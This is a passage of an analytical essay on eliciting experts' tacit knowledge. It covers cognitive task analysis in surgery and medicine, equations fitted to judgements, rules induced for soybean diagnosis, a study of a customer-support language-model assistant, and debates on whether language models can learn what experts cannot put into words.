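Cognitive task analysis tries to recover those steps by asking better questions. Researchers have described more than 100 versions of it, and most follow roughly the same course. The analyst first learns the basics from manuals and earlier papers. An expert then divides the task into a few large parts and marks the ones that need difficult thinking. This usually takes the expert less than 20 minutes. The analyst interviews several experts separately about those parts and turns each transcript into a list of actions, decisions and cues. Each expert corrects their own list. The analyst then merges the lists, and experts check the merged list, sometimes by carrying out the procedure with it beside them.

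Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, used a shortened task analysis to study the insertion of a central line, a tube that doctors pass into a large vein. They filmed a doctor inserting one into a mannequin, then played back the film, pausing at each step. The interviewer asked what information had led to the action, what else could have happened and what that would have meant, and what the doctor could have done instead. Thirteen other doctors answered similar questions in a written survey. The final list had 29 steps, at least six more than any of the published lists the researchers started from. The additions included opening the kits, positioning the machinery and laying out the equipment. The added steps all seem easy to put into words, and earlier writers may have left these three out because they thought them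 too obvious to mention.

For tasks that depend more on judgement, many analysts use the critical decision method, which the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. Militello (2026) describes the method in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. The interviewer asks the expert to recall one real, challenging incident, and together they set out a timeline. The interviewer then goes back through it, for up to two hours in all, asking at each point what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean, what they did and what else they considered. It also helps to ask where a less experienced person would have gone wrong.

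Militello worked with a children's hospital in Cincinnati that used the method to study sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is easy to miss early on. The team interviewed 14 doctors, six of them senior, and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts went through each incident separately, listed every cue the doctor had mentioned, and then settled their differences. One important cue was capillary refill, the time the skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. Doctors assessed it in different ways, so the team made a separate inventory of the signs they described. Some of these signs had been missing from the hospital's simulator training because they were hard to reproduce. The trainers wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice before each session to make them feel cold.

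The method follows half of Ericsson and Simon's advice by asking about one particular event instead of how the expert generally works, which should discourage textbook answers. But the event may have happened months ago, so the expert may infer much of the account instead of remembering it. Militello cites a study in which people told their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. That shows the stories are stable but not that they are accurate, since people can repeat a mistaken story just as consistently.

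The sepsis project also tried to check its results against doctors' performance. Eighteen doctors each worked through three simulated cases and recognised sepsis in only 19 of the 54 runs. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times higher for experts than for novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Faculty thought residents became better at spotting sepsis after the training, but there was no comparison group. Researchers have since used cognitive task analysis outside medicine, for example to reduce mathematics tutors' decisions to a three-step framework.

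### Surgeons teaching an emergency operation

The most useful measurements come from surgery. A group at the University of Southern California compared what surgeons said while teaching with what careful interviews could draw out. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube.

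The researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation, then interviewed them and three more surgeons about it. They made a gold-standard list of 46 steps and checked the teaching transcripts against it.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted while teaching | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |
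| All steps | 46 | 27.6 | 60% |

The researchers reported the first three rows, and the last row adds them up. Some percentages differ by a point from what the counts give, presumably because the counts are rounded averages. Averaging the three percentages gives 65, which overstates the share of steps omitted, because more than half of the steps are actions and surgeons omitted those least. In total, surgeons mentioned about 18 of the 46 steps, but they explained how to perform only 3.6 of the 27 actions on average, or 13 per cent.

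In the interviews, surgeons first described the operation freely, naming an average of 20 steps, hardly more than the 18 they had mentioned while teaching. Structured questions then raised the average to 31, recovering 11 of the 26 steps missing from the free descriptions. The average surgeon still left out the other 15, about a third of the whole list.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), gives scores for each surgeon. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and the trainees only watched. Interviews with the same surgeons produced a checklist of 26 steps and 16 decisions.

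| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even the most thorough surgeon described fewer than half of the decisions. After the procedure, the researchers asked each surgeon to describe it again and add anything they had left out, in case the surgeon had been simplifying for beginners. The surgeons still did not describe every step and decision.

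Each study filmed only three surgeons from a single university, and another three might have produced quite different percentages. In the colonoscopy study, one analyst did all the interviews, and nobody checked whether a second would have produced the same checklist. The pattern is more believable than the exact figures because it appeared in two different operations and matches what Ericsson and Simon had predicted about practised steps.

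### Pooling several experts

If each surgeon forgets different steps, combining their accounts should fill many of the gaps. Suppose every surgeon names two-thirds of the steps and the omissions are random and independent. Two surgeons would then both miss a given step one time in nine, and six would all miss it one time in 729. A handful of interviews would be enough for almost any procedure.

Experts share training and habits, so they probably also share omissions. Chao and Salvendy tested this in 1994 by recording what six expert programmers did while working on faulty software, which gave them a better standard than a merged list of the programmers' own accounts. No single programmer could report more than 41 per cent of the steps in diagnosing a fault, 53 per cent in fixing it or 29 per cent in interpreting a program. Combining all six accounts raised these figures to 87, 88 and 62 per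 cent, which still left more than a third of the interpretation steps unreported.

Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five experts are enough. Riggle and colleagues give three or four for inserting a central line. These numbers usually mark the point where another interview adds little to the list of steps. It is sensible to stop there, but the list may still lack steps that none of the experts can report.

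Capturing expertise is also slow, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck remained. According to Sullivan and colleagues, a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and their colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours.

### What a merged list cannot count

If a step was like the short lead of the TEA laser, and none of the six surgeons could report it, it would be missing from the cricothyrotomy list. Ten such steps would lower the average surgeon's coverage after the interview from about 67 per cent to 55 per cent (31 of 56 steps). Nobody knows how many such steps there are, if any. The omission rates therefore probably underestimate how much of their total knowledge the surgeons left out. The rates measure how much surgeons leave out of what they could put into words, which is mostly what Collins calls relational knowledge.

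A list can also include a step without explaining how to do it. One of the colonoscopy decisions is to determine how much you can push without causing harm. When entries are counted, a surgeon who mentions this gets credit for the decision, but a trainee still doesn't know how hard to push, and the surgeon may be able to judge it only by feel. The central line list similarly includes determining the angle of the needle. Riggle and colleagues call such entries high-level reminders that a course would need to fill in.

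Other features of the method push the figures the opposite way. The merged list collects steps from several surgeons, and a surgeon who works slightly differently loses marks for steps they don't use. Adding more experts lengthens the list and lowers each surgeon's score, even if nobody's knowledge has changed. Some omissions are also trivial. The colonoscopy checklist begins with obtaining the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works, and a surgeon who skips these in front of trainees is probably still conscious of them. Trainees in the room can also see things the surgeon doesn't say, so a transcript makes the teaching look worse than it was.

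The researchers attribute the omissions to automation, meaning that after enough practice the surgeons could no longer consciously recall the steps. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The surgeons recalled 11 of the omitted steps when asked structured questions, so at least those were still available to conscious recall.

Researchers can also test whether the extra steps are worth having by teaching them to learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to one of two courses in cricothyrotomy. Both courses included a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice, but one used slides, a script and a practice aid based on a list that merged the steps given by six surgeons. Surgeons who did not know which course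 each learner had taken then watched the learners operate on a model. Learners taught from the list scored an average of 17.75 out of 19 and the others 15.14, a large difference of a little over one standard deviation. The two groups did about equally well on a written test of the same procedure.

There are reasons to discount part of that result. The scoring checklist and one group's course came from the same interviews, so that group had studied something close to the marking scheme. Its instructor was also one of the surgeons who had helped make the checklist, while the other group had a different teacher. Still, the ordinary course got learners to 80 per cent of the marks. Its slides described the procedure step by step with pictures, and the learners practised with feedback, so they had other ways to pick up what a lecturer might forget to say.

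*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that points in the same direction, in which training based on cognitive task analysis beat other training by 0.87 standard deviations. So the recovered steps seem useful to learners, at least when they also get a demonstration and a chance to practise, but none of this shows that somebody could operate from the list alone.

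### When describing a skill disturbs it

Asking experts to describe what they know can sometimes impair that knowledge, though interviewers usually assume it does no harm. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported an effect of this kind, which they called verbal overshadowing. People watched a film of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task, and afterwards everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. In the first experiment, 38 per cent of those who had described the face chose correctly, compared with 64 per cent of those who had not. Describing the face seemed to make people worse at recognising it, and recognising a face was Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge.

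Later studies found smaller effects, so in 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan published in advance. Describing the face straight after the film lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points across 31 laboratories. When people waited 20 minutes before describing it, the drop was 16 points across 22 laboratories. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing and is smaller than the original 26 points. Every set of photographs included the robber, so part of the drop may be due to people becoming more cautious about choosing anyone.

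Most of those people were students looking at a stranger, so the result is weak evidence about experts. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson came closer to testing experts in a 2008 study of golfers, who practised a putt, spent five minutes either describing it in detail or doing something unrelated, and then tried it again. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt needed about twice as many attempts to get back to their earlier standard as those who had not. Describing it did not hurt the less skilled golfers. Even the more skilled golfers were only of intermediate ability, and the study tested them a few minutes later, so it does not show lasting damage.

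Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this. They held that speaking changes a person's thinking only when it calls for information the person would not otherwise attend to. Voicing the next move in a puzzle doesn't do that, but describing the wrist movement in a putt probably does. Their 1998 paper, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, similarly contrasts thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking. A cognitive task analysis relies heavily on explanation, so its questions may alter the thinking they are meant to record. This matters less for a surgeon helping to write a procedure than for a golfer about to play in a tournament, because the surgeon doesn't have to operate right after the interview.

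In experiments published in 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked university golfers and novices to describe the steps in a typical putt, and then the particular putt they had just made. The experts gave fuller accounts of putting in general but remembered less than the novices about the putt they had just made, an effect Beilock and Carr called "expertise-induced amnesia". When experienced golfers had to use an oddly shaped and weighted putter, they had to pay attention again, and they remembered more.

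An expert can therefore give a long, confident general description of a task without drawing on any memory of doing it. That would help explain why surgeons who could talk fluently about an operation still left out most of its steps. The odd putter result is also a reason to ask experts about difficult incidents, as interviewers do in the critical decision method, because an expert is more likely to have been paying attention when something was going wrong. But such interviews may recover little about routine cases, which make up most of an expert's work.

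## Learning from what experts do instead of what they say

Routine cases leave records. A hospital's files, for example, hold thousands of diagnoses, including many that the doctors no longer remember making. Researchers can look for patterns in these decisions without asking the experts to explain them.

### Fitting an equation to judgements

Policy capturing is a simple way of doing this. The researcher describes each case by a few numbers, called cues, asks an expert to rate many cases, and finds the equation that best predicts the ratings. For K cues it is usually

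ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K

Here ŷ is the predicted rating, the x's are the cues, and b₁ to b_K are the weights on them. Linear regression finds the values of b that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

Suppose an admissions officer rates four applicants out of 100 after seeing their grades and interview marks.

| Applicant | Grades, out of 10 | Interview, out of 10 | Officer's rating | Equation's prediction |
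|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 34 | 33 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 58 | 57 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 68 | 69 |

The two applicants with high grades average 63 and the two with low grades average 27. Six extra marks for grades are therefore worth 36 points, or 6 points a mark. The same calculation for interviews gives 51 − 39 = 12 points, or 2 points a mark. With a constant of 5, the equation is ŷ = 5 + 6 × grades + 2 × interview. If the officer says that grades and interviews count equally, that is not how the officer rated these applicants, because grades counted three times as much. A real study needs far more than four cases, since an equation with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any four ratings fairly well.

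In Morris and colleagues' study of rental homes, the weights people reported were close to the fitted ones. People seem to do worse when they have to write out complete rules. In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) asked business students to grade up to 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, using four attributes such as teaching method and attitude to students. The students then wrote if–then rules to reproduce their grades. Grading took most of them less than 20 minutes, but writing the rules took most of them more than an hour, and only 14 of the 39 who had graded lecturers finished the rules to their own satisfaction.

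The researchers fitted equations to 70 per cent of each student's grades and tested them on the rest. The equations predicted these grades better than the student's own written rules did for 13 of the 14 students. The average squared error was 1.36 for the written rules and 0.57 for the equations. (The printed averages are about 7 per cent lower, apparently because the researchers divided by 15 instead of 14.) Predicting the average grade for every lecturer would have produced an error of about 0.98, which is lower than the average error of the written rules.

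The participants were students rather than experts, and unlike MYCIN's doctors, they had no chance to test and revise their rules. The task was also much more demanding than Morris's. Four attributes with five values each make 625 possible lecturers, and the students wrote about 13 rules each to cover them. Knowing that one attribute matters more than another is probably easier than stating what to do with every combination.

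### When the equation beats the expert

An equation fitted to a person's judgements can also be more accurate than that person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a separate equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and compared both the ratings and the equations' predictions with the diagnoses.

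Twenty-five of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than their own equations. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions correlated 0.31. In a harder test, Goldberg fitted each equation to about 86 patients and compared it with the psychologist on the other 775. The equations were still more accurate in 72 per cent of those comparisons.

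This seems odd, since the equation contains nothing except what the psychologist's ratings supplied. Goldberg explains it with a formula from earlier research on judgement:

r = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

The judge's accuracy is r. R_e measures how well the best possible linear equation predicts the true diagnoses, and R_s measures how well a linear equation fitted to the judge predicts the judge's diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the cues roughly correctly. C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge departs from the equation fitted to them in the right direction. That equation has an accuracy of G · R_e.

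For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The equation's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Departing from the equation lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, but some of the departures were right, which restored only about 0.05.

Some of the departures were probably inconsistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on another day, and these random changes can only reduce accuracy. The equation removes them because it always gives the same answer for the same scores. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists should also cancel most of the random changes. The averaged ratings reached 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 of an equation fitted to them. This fits the explanation, although averaging also cancels individual quirks.

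The advantage was small, and at one of the seven sites the typical psychologist beat the equation by 0.07. The most accurate psychologist scored 0.39 overall, well above the typical equation. A simple formula from earlier research that had used the true diagnoses reached 0.44. Policy capturing is therefore most useful when nobody has good records of the outcomes. If such records exist, fitting the equation to them makes more sense, because a model of the judge also copies the judge's mistaken beliefs about which cues matter.

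In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled roughly five decades of studies that used this formula, covering 249 judgement tasks. They found that people's accuracy was fairly high on average and varied little between the laboratory and the field. They also examined when an equation is more likely to outperform the person it imitates. Across such studies, equations have tended to do better, especially where there is an objective standard of accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which could make results look more varied than they are.

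An accurate equation doesn't necessarily describe how the expert thinks. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The correct answers followed a rule in which the effect of one cue depended on the others, so no linear equation could match it exactly. By the end of training, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, but a linear equation fitted to those judgements correlated 0.89 with the correct answers. The equation gave better answers than the person did, but it would be wrong to read it as a description of the person's method.

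Like the evaluation of MYCIN, Goldberg's study covers how experts combine information but not how they notice it, because the psychologists started with 11 numbers that somebody had already produced to describe each patient.

### Diagnosing soybeans from rules and from cases

Many kinds of expertise are hard to express as an equation. Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed programs that learned if–then rules from examples instead. *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared rules obtained from experts with rules that such a program had learned from diagnosed cases of soybean disease. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting expert system and details both sets of rules.

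The system covered 17 diseases. The researchers described each plant using features that a grower could check without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' accounts of how they diagnosed diseases. For powdery mildew, the important signs were that the disease appeared in August or September, the leaves were abnormal, and mildew was growing on their upper surface. Low rainfall and a normal or high temperature were confirming signs. Important signs carried 80 per cent of the weight and confirming signs 20 per cent. A plant with all three important signs and one of the two confirming signs therefore scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for powdery mildew. The system ranked the diseases by score.

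For the other set, the researchers gave the program a few hundred cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed. Programs of this kind start from a case of one disease and look for a combination of features that fits as many other cases of that disease as possible, but no case of a different disease. If one combination can't cover them all, the program adds another, joined by "or". The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 cases.

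| Result | Pathologists' stated rules | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules did much better than the first row suggests. They nearly always included the right disease among about three suggestions, but often ranked another above it. MYCIN's doctors also found it easier to link findings with diseases than to put numbers on the links. The researchers had assumed the 80–20 split between important and confirming signs, which may have caused some of the poor ranking.

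The induced rules also depended on experts. The program learned from pathologists' diagnoses, and Ben-David and Mandel point out that it also started with some knowledge from experts. So the experiment compared two ways of using the pathologists' knowledge, and their diagnoses were a better source than their explanations.

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, tells a more dramatic version, with figures from a 1976 report. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules diagnosed 83 per cent of 376 new cases correctly, while the rules a program had induced got all but one right. Jacobsen revised his rules and reached 93 per cent, then replaced them with the program's rules for his own reference. Michie was hardly neutral, since his laboratory had developed software that learned rules from examples, and a version of it was on sale. But if the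 story is accurate, the program produced a text that an expert could read and preferred to his own.

The comparison may have been unfair to the experts. Marion Edwards re-examined the work in 1991 and could not reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules, but this proves little by itself because her data turned out not to be the original data. She also found that the printed rule for one root rot required below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases in the public data had occurred in above-normal rainfall. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed her findings on to the keepers of the public data. If the reversed condition was also in the tested program, it would have lowered the experts' score, but one rule could not account for the 26-point gap.

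Induced rules can also be hard to make sense of, even when they are short. One of the program's rules for purple seed stain can apply when the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size, even if the seeds are not purple. Those features were presumably enough to separate this disease from the others in the training cases, but a grower who learned the rule would have a strange idea of purple seed stain and might confuse it with a disease that was not in those cases.

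### Polanyi's paradox

Programs like Michalski's still produced rules that people could read. Later machine learning often did not, and the economist David Autor has described why this mattered for automation. A conventional program needs somebody to spell out each step, so people could automate bookkeeping long before they could automate tasks they perform without knowing how, such as Autor's example of breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl. In 2014 he called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox".

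People can recognise a chair without being able to say how. Machine learning gets round this obstacle because a program can learn from thousands of labelled pictures, without anyone having to define a chair. The program can then do the task, but its skill is in a very large number of weights that nobody can read as instructions, so the knowledge is still not explicit. In a separate test, some researchers have since asked language models to report how heavily they rely on different cues.

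Readable rules lose more accuracy on some tasks than on others. Ben-David and Mandel also trained neural networks on the students' grades. The networks' average squared error was 0.34, against 0.57 for the equations, but most of the difference came from one student whose equation failed badly. Without that student, the errors were 0.32 and 0.35. For the other students, then, an equation with four weights was about as accurate as a network that nobody could read. A short equation would do much worse at recognising faces, because there is no agreed list of four features to put into it.

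### A customer-support assistant

Language models made it possible to pass on a skill in words without stating the rule behind it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant for customer-support agents at a large American business-software company. The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to follow each agent's typed conversation with a customer and suggest replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore.

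The researchers had data on 5,172 agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. This helps rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a month of easier questions. It is weaker evidence than a random assignment would give, because the agents who got the assistant early might have been about to improve anyway.

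Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more customer problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, and agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, reported gains of 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices, figures people still quote.

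One would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned habits from the best agents and passed them to the others, since the best agents would have little to gain from their own habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the text of conversations from before and after agents got the assistant, and found what they call suggestive evidence that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. But the assistant also improved agents' English, particularly for those outside the United States, and more fluent English could by itself make a weaker agent's messages resemble a stronger agent's.

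The assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, which let the researchers test whether agents had learned anything from it. Agents remained more productive during these outages than they had been before they got the assistant. If they had only been copying suggestions, their performance should have dropped back to its old level. The effect was strongest among agents who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely. That comparison is weaker evidence than the outages themselves, because agents who follow suggestions closely may also be quick learners.

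The agents appear to have kept some know-how, although the assistant never gave them rules. Each suggested reply was explicit but addressed only one customer's problem, so the agents had to work out over many conversations when else to use it. Michie noticed that experts teach apprentices in much the same way, mostly through a carefully ordered series of examples. The assistant's examples came in whatever order customers called, but the agents saw each one just when they needed it.

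So the study is good evidence that a language model can help to spread know-how, but weak evidence that it can externalise it, because nobody asked the model to write down what the best agents did differently or tested whether a new agent could learn from such a text. The study also doesn't show which kind of tacit knowledge the agents picked up. Much of it may have been relational in Collins's sense, such as the usual fix for a common error or a polite way to ask for a password, which an experienced agent could have written on a single page. But the gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which a single page would probably leave out. In 2026, researchers tried to obtain written rules from records of expert tutoring.

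Customer support by chat also suits this approach unusually well because the typed record includes nearly everything an agent does for a customer, whereas a transcript of an operation would not show how hard the surgeon pressed.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) supports the finding about weaker workers. In this later, large randomised trial of an assistant for customer-service agents on Alibaba's shopping platform, the agents with the lowest ratings beforehand gained the most in customer ratings. The paper leaves open whether such assistants make people more or less skilled in the long run.

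The best agents may matter most in the long run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new solutions to learn from, particularly for problems nobody has met before.

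## Language models and the claim that everything can be put into words

The customer-support assistant could learn the best agents' habits because nearly all of their work was already typed. The education researcher Punya Mishra (2025) attributes a much broader assumption to language models, writing in *Large Language Models* that they operate as if "everything can and must be spoken". Mishra was contrasting them with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who ended his *Tractatus* by advising silence on what people cannot speak about.

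Language models do behave as if everything "must" be put into words, since they respond to any prompt with text, and even a refusal is text. Mishra's complaint is largely that they don't stop when they should. But producing text for every prompt does not show that everything "can" be put into words.

### Three claims in one

The idea that everything can be put into words covers three claims that people often confuse. The rule claim is that people can state all know-how as rules, which is roughly what the builders of expert systems needed to be true. The trace claim is that all know-how leaves enough traces in text for a network to learn it. The read-back claim is that somebody can put whatever a network has learned back into words.

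People can use grammar correctly without being able to state its rules. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and find "an old little lovely house" wrong, but few could give the rule for ordering the adjectives, and linguists still argue over parts of English grammar. Language models learned to write grammatical English by training on an enormous number of sentences, without needing anyone to supply such rules.

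So written sentences contain enough traces of English grammar for a network to learn most of it, which supports the trace claim for one skill. This doesn't show that anyone could write a complete set of rules, since the training never required one. It also doesn't show that the model, or a researcher studying its weights, could write down what it learned. Children can speak well without being able to do this. Researchers have tested the read-back claim in separate experiments.

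Grammar is also among the easiest skills to learn from text, because every sentence is an example of someone using it. Computer code and the recorded moves of a chess game are also examples of people using a skill. A recipe, by contrast, is a description of baking, and it contains only what the baker noticed and thought worth writing down.

Models have still learned a surprising amount from reports. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott gives the example "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Trott had assumed that readers need some experience of rocks and vases to work out what "it" refers to. But some models trained only on text respond to such sentences much as people do, though they do worse than people on many tasks of this kind.

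One explanation is that text is compact because writers record the facts people care about and leave out the rest. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, points out that the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5. Rothschild argues that this compression is why networks trained on text learned to reason about many different subjects when networks trained on other material had not. The same compression is a problem for tacit knowledge, though. If every writer in a trade leaves out a detail because it seems too obvious to mention, a model has little chance of learning it from their writing.

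Before chatbots became popular, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued in *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021) that AI researchers had once relied on knowledge people could state, but had swung so far towards learning from data that they now made machines learn things people could have told them. If he is right, it is odd to say that language models succeed by assuming everything can be stated. Where they got past the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, they did so partly because nobody had to state the knowledge first.

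### What a written test can show

Trott doubts that researchers could settle whether everything can be put into words by testing a text-only model on more and more skills until it fails at one. Both the task and the model's answer have to be in words. If someone can write down the task and the right answers, a model could in principle learn to produce those answers from text, if only by storing an enormous table of questions and replies. And the test cannot include any part of a skill that cannot be put into words.

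High scores are therefore weaker evidence for the trace claim than they seem. If a model passes every written exam on baking, we learn that text contains the answers to those exams. The exams don't test how dough feels, so a perfect score is no evidence either way about whether text captures that.

What people find hard to say also depends on their language. Trott notes that English speakers agree much more on words for what they see than for what they smell, but that the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, name smells as consistently as sights. Some things that seem impossible to describe in English may just lack a vocabulary. Pain is harder to describe because nobody else can feel it and check the word, but doctors still learn something useful from a questionnaire that lets patients choose among words such as "throbbing" and "burning".

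### The paper that physicists ignored

Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne make the most detailed case against the trace claim in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that new scientific knowledge begins as talk within small groups of experts. Most new ideas never leave these groups. The rest pass into emails, preprints and journals, and eventually into textbooks, with experts agreeing more at each stage. Language models get only the written part, so Collins and Thorne expect them to be reliable on settled science and poor at the frontier.

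Their main example comes from a 2014 study in which Collins sent a paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper's author, a university physics professor, doubted that the standard detectors, which send light along evacuated tubes, could detect the waves. One physicist said of him, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all decided to ignore the paper. Collins drew up eight reasons for ignoring it, based on their answers and his own knowledge of the field.

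The left-hand column below gives these reasons in plainer words. The right-hand column lists written evidence that a model might use instead, and does not come from Collins and Thorne.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Written evidence of the same thing |
|---|---|
| Physicists' training directs their attention elsewhere | Which journals and ideas mainstream papers cite |
| Something about the style is wrong | The wording of many mainstream and fringe papers |
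| They have never heard of the journal | How often other journals cite it |
| They have never heard of the author | How often other physicists cite the author |
| They have never come across this article or a similar one by the author | Mentions of the author's articles in later papers |
| The author has accomplished little in science | The author's publication record |
| The journal and the paper draw on a closed circle of authors and citations | The pattern of citations |
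| It is a typical anti-relativity paper, and that dispute is over | Decades of published argument about relativity |

Collins supplied the reason about training, and the physicists reported the other seven. Collins and Thorne consider nearly all of them tacit. They think the closed circle could be turned into a self-citation index, but they doubt that anyone could say where to set the limit, and they joke that their own paper might fail because it cites Collins so often. In their view, physicists learn to make these judgements during a long apprenticeship, mostly through conversations with colleagues, which language models don't take part in.

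This explains how physicists learn to recognise a fringe paper, but it doesn't show that a model would fail to. Collins and Thorne don't report testing a model on the professor's paper, which would have been easy. They also concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" using written sources alone. When they asked a panel of models about the discredited idea that vaccines cause autism, every model rejected it. They attribute this to the consensus in the literature, perhaps with corrections by developers. Physicists have long rejected anti-relativity papers in print too, so a model might recognise the professor's paper as fringe just as easily.

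Collins and Thorne also argue that physicists would not want statistics to decide what they read, because the statistics are always against a new idea at first. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Physicists seriously examined Joseph Weber's claim that his metal-bar detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed, and Collins and Thorne say a wild idea is more likely to get a hearing when its promoter has earned respect. This is a good reason to want more than a citation count, but a language model trained on text about Weber might also be able to recognize when an unlikely idea deserves attention.

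The list also makes the knowledge look less tacit than Collins and Thorne suggest. The physicists gave seven of the eight reasons when asked. They would probably never have put these reasons in a journal article, but now anyone can read them. A reader still can't learn from the list how to recognise the wrong style, or what to do when the reasons conflict, as they would if a respected physicist published in an unknown journal.

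### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Models seem to get better at recognising when an unusual detail matters. Collins and Thorne argue that this is mostly an illusion, and that the human writing the models draw on is improving instead. They illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant chooses one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat. The contestant should switch to B, because A still has its original 1/3 chance of hiding the car, which leaves B with a 2/3 chance.

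In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT the same question but said the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that either online discussion of the glass doors had got into the training data or developers had fixed the answer by hand.

A new version of the Monty Hall problem, tested on 20 models in April 2025, makes the players survivors of an apocalypse. The contestant has chosen A, the host has revealed a goat in C, and the models are asked whether the contestant should switch to B. All 20 said yes. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Someone who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one, against 1/3 for B. If the host allowed it, choosing C would be better still, because it certainly contains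 a goat.

Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle to a group of people and then asked them the new question. They discarded four of the 14 replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the standard solution. The ten remaining respondents all raised the possibility that the goat was worth more than the car, although two wrongly put the odds at 50:50.

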